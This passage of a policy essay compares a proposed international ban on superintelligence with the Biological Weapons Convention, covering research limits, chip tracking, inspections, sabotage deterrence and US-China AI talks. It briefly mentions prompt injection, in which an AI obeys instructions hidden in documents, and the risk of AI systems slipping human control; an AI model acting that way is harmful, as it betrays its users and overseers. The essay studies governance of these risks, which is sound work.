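| Interpretability, the study of how existing models work internally | Mostly permitted | It trains no new model, though a discovery might show how to build better ones |
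| Training a small model to be more honest | Mostly permitted | It needs little computing and does not aim at greater capability |
| Inventing a new way to train large models to follow instructions | Doubtful | It might also make them more capable, and large runs could use only listed techniques |
| Using AI agents to invent alignment methods | Doubtful | The same agents might invent ways to make AI more capable |
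| Building a stronger model to see whether alignment methods still work on it | Forbidden above 10²⁴ calculations without an exemption | The run exceeds the limit on new models |
| Finding a much cheaper way to train general-purpose AI, even for safety experiments | Forbidden or controlled | The restriction depends on the likely effect, whatever the motive |

The draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even above the highest limit, although either the United States or China could veto the decision.

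The projects whose approval is in doubt matter most, because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Officials would have good reason to refuse them. If Anyone Builds It points out that nobody knows whether AI is one breakthrough or five away from being able to improve itself. Approving the wrong experiment might help to cause a catastrophe, while an official who refused a useful one would probably never hear about the loss.

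Even permitted work could become slow and unattractive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might enforce rules like those in the draft, which Scher helped to write. Researchers whose lawful work resembled banned work might have to register their plans in advance, submit results for review before publication and use computers that record what they do. Some might have to work in secure rooms without their own devices. Scher notes that reviews of medical research are slow but thinks automation could make such reviews much faster. He also warns that badly designed rules could damage permitted research.

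He expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If alignment researchers faced even part of that stigma, some would leave for safer careers. American biodefence carried a stigma after 1969 even though it was lawful.

### Whether Claude could keep its job

A ban would conflict most directly with the newest kind of alignment research, in which AI does the work. An agent that can invent a way to make a model more honest has most of the skills needed to invent a way to make one more capable. A government would therefore have trouble stopping AI agents from doing capabilities research while still letting them do alignment research.

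In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft focuses on training and lets people keep using those models. They warned that governments would also have to control how AI is used if it could substantially automate its own development.

By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research when any treaty took effect. He therefore considered software that would scan what people ask models to do, and chips that would run only approved models. Officials might approve a model only if developers had removed its knowledge of AI research or trained it to refuse such work. He acknowledged that none of these methods was reliable yet. If they were, they would probably also shut down agents like those in the August study.

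One possible compromise is to run such agents only in licensed laboratories, with inspectors watching. This would preserve some of the research but concentrate it in a few places, and outsiders would find it harder to repeat the experiments.

People disagree about how much would be lost if a ban stopped these agents. Anthropic considers them increasingly important because alignment research has to keep pace with AI that is beginning to build itself, but a ban that worked would remove that need. Scher and colleagues also regard relying on AI to solve alignment as an irresponsible gamble, because the first suitable systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may not be safe to trust with it. Someone who agrees with them would have little regret about giving up the agents.

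### Who would pay

The August study shows how closely some of this research depends on a company. Two of its three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, the agents ran on Anthropic's models, and the experiment on Opus 4.8 required a version from before most of its alignment training. But the 28 human participants had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and Chen and colleagues contrast them with researchers at the leading laboratories, who may have more time and resources. This suggests that a fair amount of expertise exists outside those laboratories, although it doesn't show how much of the field's money comes from companies.

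Company funding for safety research is also insecure without a ban. In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to automate alignment research, and it has since disbanded the team. Critics who blame a ban for lost company research should therefore count only the research that companies would otherwise have kept funding, which may be less than they fund today.

Scher expects that companies could still sell access to their existing models under a treaty. They would have a commercial reason to make those models honest and hard to misuse, but much less reason to study systems that nobody was allowed to build. For a similar reason, the United States kept testing nuclear weapons underground after its readiness to test them in the atmosphere had lapsed.

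If a ban were set to end when alignment research succeeded, companies that still hoped to build superintelligence might fund that research as their only lawful way to resume development. The BWC creates no such incentive because it is permanent. But these companies would also profit from claiming success too early, so governments would need researchers who did not depend on company money.

The MIRI draft's articles require research on better ways to monitor chips, but they don't require support for alignment research. The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips and controlling research, but none for alignment. An appendix recommends that governments fund safety research and recruit people to do it. Another describes a stage after the treaty takes effect in which the world would focus on alignment and other problems, but Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical scenario,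 not a recommendation. Kennedy's assurances to the Senate in 1963 were firmer than the draft's support for safety research, and even they weakened within a decade. Negotiators could fix the omission by adding an article that requires each member to fund alignment research and report on it every year.

### What would end the ban

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions would also include strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add others about unemployment or the concentration of power.

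The conditions on alignment are reasonable but hard to satisfy under the treaty's rules. Researchers could build a record of fixing faults in existing models, as the agents did in August 2026. But to show that the same methods work on much stronger models, they would eventually have to build some, which the treaty forbids without an exemption. One option is to raise the limit in small steps and test the methods at each one. The draft allows officials to change the limits, but it does not set out these steps or specify who would judge the results.

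Politics could also keep the ban in place after the science was ready. The United States, China and any other state that had joined the treaty's ruling council would all have to agree to change it. The United States or China might refuse because it expected to lose the race that followed. Opponents of a pause raised a similar worry in 2023, pointing out that some moratoriums end quickly, like the one on gene-splicing experiments in 1974, while others become permanent law.

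Alignment research would matter most if the ban began to fail. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between keeping the treaty, at the risk that a hidden programme would build superintelligence, and taking the risk of ending it to build superintelligence themselves. The second choice would be more dangerous if governments had neglected alignment research during the ban.

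### A vaccine works without the attacker's help

An anthrax vaccine protects a country's soldiers whatever the attacker does, as long as it works against the strain used. Alignment research offers this kind of protection only in part. If a hidden programme builds a superintelligence, a method for controlling it helps only if the people running that programme have used it.

If a good method would reduce the chance of losing control from 50 to 20 per cent, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the hidden programme uses it, the risk falls to 40 per cent, a third of the full reduction. Publishing the method makes its use more likely. Anthropic has released the software behind its automated researchers so that others can align their own models, and a secret laboratory could download it too. The methods may also take little effort to apply, since Sonnet's correction of Opus needed only about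 2,400 training examples. A developer who wanted to survive would have good reason to use published methods, but one racing to finish before inspectors arrived might skip them.

Even a developer who used the method might not make anyone else safer. A hostile government might want a superintelligence so that it could dominate its rivals, and a published method could remove the danger that the system would turn on its makers while making it a more reliable weapon against everyone else. Vaccine research can also help an attacker protect his own troops, but the defender's vaccine still works.

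Some alignment research protects whoever applies it. One of the ten faults in the August study was prompt injection, in which an AI system obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document or web page. A country that fixed this fault in its own systems would be harder to attack, whether or not the attacker had done the same. Work on detecting AI agents that misbehave could help in a similar way.

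Scher and colleagues doubt that such defences could ever be enough against superintelligence, because attackers might develop new weapons faster than defenders could build protection. If they are right, neglecting alignment research during a ban would add less to a country's risk from a hidden programme than neglecting vaccines would add to its risk from a hidden biological weapon. Neglecting alignment research would do more harm by prolonging the ban than by leaving the country exposed.

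## Whether a hidden AI programme would be noticed in time

A country's exposure would also depend on whether anyone found a hidden project early enough to stop it. Western analysts suspected the Soviet biological programme for years, but a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. A large AI project would be easier to see, because it needs expensive, specialised chips, people who know how to use them, a big building and a lot of electricity.

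### The traces a project would leave

Very few companies make AI chips, so investigators can start with sales records. According to Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors in them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that further checking would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China.

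An H100 AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines, substations and waste heat. Some ordinary factories use similar amounts of power, so satellite images mainly help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Inspectors would recognise a data centre immediately once inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts could also reveal secret construction.

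The table shows how these signs weaken as a project shrinks. The last two columns come from Scher and colleagues, who assume a project uses its chips efficiently. The limit is 10²⁴ calculations, above which their draft bans training new models.

| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach the limit | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
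| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

These judgements may be too optimistic if a government is trying to hide its programme. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that nobody could completely rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

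A hidden project would break the treaty's computing limit long before it produced a superintelligence, though nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit, a project with 100,000 chips would need about four months, one with 10,000 would need just over three years, and one with 1,000 would need 32 years. In that case, a hidden project would have to be large enough to attract attention or slow enough to give investigators years to find it.

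The people involved are harder to count than the chips. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors, and Scher and colleagues think that hundreds of people, rather than thousands, are critical to the most advanced work. A team of 200 working for three years would put in 600 person-years. At the rate assumed earlier, one disclosure per thousand person-years, the chance that nobody told a foreign government would be 55 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the larger project in that example. With a small team, there are also fewer people whose colleagues might notice that they have stopped publishing or changed jobs.

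AI agents could shrink the team further. In his 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, a project will need only computing power, and few people will be left to report it.

Research is also much easier to hide than training. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would eventually need more chips to be sure its methods worked.

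### What the verification proposals would check

Under the MIRI draft, each member would have 120 days to gather every cluster of more than sixteen H100s into declared buildings and send the treaty's technical body a register of them. The member would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The technical body would monitor the buildings continuously, and runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Authorities would start watching the largest data centres on the first day but might need two years to find the smallest clusters.

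The draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice searches of sites suspected of undeclared activity. The host must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's ruling council has agreed unanimously, and at first the council would consist of the United States and China. An American request to search a Chinese site would therefore need China's consent. The BWC has a similar weakness, because the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

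A refusal would itself look suspicious, and the draft encourages both powers to keep using their own intelligence services. But the United States could still end up roughly where it was in 1980, with a suspicion it could not prove to anyone else.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also considered it hard to predict how well it would prevent secret state projects. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if they had the political will. But most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of development. Until devices attached to chips can reliably report what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to visit data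 centres in person.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to spread a single training run across several data centres, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones too.

Scher, in the 2026 paper, is the least confident and remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research. He lists 28 measures for enforcing one, but 17 of them apply only to organisations or chips that the inspectors already know about. Eight are for secret projects, and three are meant to stop dangerous knowledge and AI systems from spreading. He calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence to work best against them. He suggests asylum for informants' families, and large rewards like those of the American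 financial regulator, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010.

One of the 17 measures, the review of training code, might expose a hidden project indirectly. If a secret laboratory invented a better training method but needed declared chips to use it on a large scale, inspectors might notice an unpublished method in the code. The review would not help if the laboratory had enough undeclared chips.

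Aaron Scher is an author of all three works, so their similar judgements count for little more than one. His institute wants a ban, which makes its doubts about verification more persuasive than its optimism.

Even a well-run register could mislead. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves a million chips unaccounted for, about 5 per cent of the total. A government could truthfully announce that inspectors had located 95 per cent of the world's AI chips while enough chips for ten very large data centres were still missing. Similarly, visitors to Russia in the 1990s could see the open laboratories but not the military ones.

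### How assurance could decay

Inspectors would have a harder job if the computing needed to build AI kept falling. If the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log f years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others, which gives about 2.1 years. That factor is an average, and progress can be sudden. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold reduction to the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models.

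Leahy and Alfour's figures for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, imply that the cost of training an equivalent model has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But that estimate reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, and the original training cost is uncertain.

The 6x and 60x rates in the table are assumptions that illustrate the effect of faster progress. A year with one advance as large as the transformer would exceed 6x, and a year with two would come close to 60x.

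| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time for a tenfold fall at a quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, a project that needed 10,000 chips when a ban began would need only 100 about four years later. Intelligence agencies can probably find a project that uses 10,000 chips, but they might well miss one that uses 100.

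However, researchers achieved the 3x rate in open competition, with large budgets and published results. A ban would remove most of these advantages, and Scher expects it to cut the effort put into frontier research by at least 90 per cent. The last column of the table assumes, as a guess, that progress would slow to a quarter of its former pace. The hundredfold fall would then take nearly seventeen years, four times as long as at the full 3x rate. A small hidden project might also gain less than the average suggests, because some of the most important improvements work differently at small and large scales. But AI agents could replace many of the researchers the ban had driven away.

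Inspectors could respond to cheaper AI by lowering the limits. The head of the draft treaty's technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each reduction would require inspectors to check many more small clusters. If nobody lowered the limits, inspectors could go on issuing clean reports that provided less assurance every year. Governments that trusted those reports as much as they had at the start would have false assurance, even though the treaty provided for verification.

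### How much time detection would leave

In the Soviet case, more than nine years passed between the American intelligence committee's finding of March 1980 and the first senior defector in 1989. The same delay could be disastrous for a ban on superintelligence. If the computing needed for a dangerous system fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years. Even at a quarter of that pace, it would fall about twelvefold.

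Proof might come sooner, because the MIRI draft makes violations easier to recognise than the BWC does. Legality under the BWC depends on the owner's intentions, but under the draft a large undeclared cluster, such as one with a thousand chips, is a violation whatever its purpose. Any unauthorised training above the draft's limits is also presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence.

The draft also sets short deadlines. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then approved a search at once, inspectors could enter the site about a week after the complaint. In the earlier example of a four-month training run with 100,000 chips, a complaint halfway through would leave about seven weeks to act on the inspectors' findings. Investigators would have much longer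 if they noticed the building under construction or the chips going missing.

Governments could gain more time by destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories that make them. Anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they thought monitoring could work, and because people would lose the use of existing AI systems.

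### The draft treaty's answer to a violation

If the council confirmed a violation, it could require extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These are a last resort, but any member may take them on "credible evidence" without a vote, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A member could therefore launch an airstrike on a suspected site without the council's approval, even though a search of the same site would need the consent of both superpowers.

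The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a superpower that had bombed the wrong building could presumably block any finding against itself. Such a mistake is a realistic danger, given that American agencies had "high confidence" in 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments would act in self-defence whatever a treaty allowed, and that openly stating the consequences makes them a better deterrent. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that governments are willing to attack a forbidden programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China would be much more hesitant to bomb each other, so the penalty would be least believable against the two countries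 most able to build a superintelligence.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on similar threats without a ban. They doubt that voluntary pauses can restrain competition between states. They describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. No state would dare to seek dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the state to lose control of its AI or to use it against them. They could secretly disrupt the training or physically attack the data centres.

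Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already close to this position. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals see what happens inside them.

Under this strategy, governments don't have to believe each other's promises, which removes one source of false assurance, but they still have to see what their rivals are doing. Sabotage threatens a large, known data centre much more than a hidden one, so the strategy would restrain an open race better than a secret programme. The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its most advanced work, which conflicts with the openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

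For sabotage to stop a hidden project, analysts would have to notice the project in time, leaders would have to believe them, the government would have to decide to act, and the attack would have to succeed. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping the project would be only 41 per cent. A damaged project could also start again somewhere else. Sabotage that only returned a violator to its starting point would be what Iklé called a restorative measure, which is a poor deterrent.

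There is also no agreed point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe both setting that threshold and monitoring rivals' projects as "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution. If two nuclear powers set different thresholds, one might attack work that the other considered normal. A ban would at least give them a common definition of a violation.

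### What a compliant state would need ready

Most of these preparations would be useful whether a state relied on a treaty or on threats. Scher and colleagues suggest several that governments could begin before any treaty exists, such as locating AI chips and testing verification methods. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the American government might safely run its own project to build human-level AI, which is almost the opposite of a ban. But her proposals for following rivals' progress and planning for emergencies would also suit a country that had stopped. Together the two works suggest that a compliant state would need:

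- an up-to-date account of where AI chips and large data centres are, including smuggled chips;
- analysts who understand AI well enough to judge an ambiguous report, and a way for them to disagree with their superiors;
- a fast route from those analysts to national leaders;
- asylum, protection and perhaps money for foreign informants;
- tested inspection equipment, with people trained to use it;
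- response plans for events such as a rival's secret project or the theft of an advanced model;
- a direct line to the rival government, to prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack.

The state would also need continuing alignment research and evidence that it could publish, since secret evidence convinced few outsiders about yellow rain.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings that American agencies introduced in 1959, as an encouraging precedent for the fast route. Within a year, it had cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Analysts' messages now arrive quickly, but leaders may not believe them. In the Sverdlovsk case, disbelief and disagreement caused more delay than slow messages did.

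### AI and biological weapons compared

The BWC is an imperfect guide to a ban on superintelligence, because the technologies differ in ways that affect both detection and defence.

| | Biological weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Most equipment has peaceful uses, and a small laboratory is enough for research | Large training runs need conspicuous data centres, but much research needs few chips |
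| Speed | The Soviet programme ran for about twenty years after the ban, and its costly new research added little to the stockpile | Training might take months once the chips are in place |
| Danger to the violator | Accidents such as the one at Sverdlovsk | Possibly the death of everyone, including the violator |
| Possible defence | Vaccines, masks, detectors and treatment | Cyber defences and safer AI methods, which may not be enough |

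A ban on superintelligence would probably be easier to check in its first few years than the Biological Weapons Convention has ever been, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories, while germs reproduce themselves. If a dangerous system later needed only a few dozen chips, a secret AI project could be as hard to find as a germ laboratory and might succeed much faster.

Governments that recognise the danger a hidden AI programme poses to themselves should be less inclined to cheat, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. But the Soviet government did not give up its biological weapons programme after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. A government willing to accept such accidents might also underestimate the risk of losing control of an AI system.

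Early detection is more valuable when defences are weak. A country that missed a hidden germ programme could still vaccinate its soldiers and treat its sick, but it might be unable to recover from missing a successful attempt at superintelligence. A government with a limited budget should therefore probably spend a larger share of it on detection than it would for biological weapons.

### What governments and companies have agreed

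No government has yet accepted inspections to enforce limits on AI. The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in California, where President Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American fears about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said China viewed proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". That November the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

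Their interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

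Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to warn each other about incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, but not to agree on comprehensive rules. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

On 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to take the talks further at a meeting in Shenzhen later that month, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

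A government with a secret project would be very unlikely to report it through this channel, so a lack of reports would be no evidence of restraint. The channel could still prevent a disaster if it let one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

Separately, the heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Even a diligent auditor would see only the companies that signed, so could not reveal a secret project run by a government or a foreign competitor.

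Scher and colleagues outline one possible six-stage route to their treaty. Secure communication channels come in the second stage, and negotiations on training limits and inspections begin only in the third. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.
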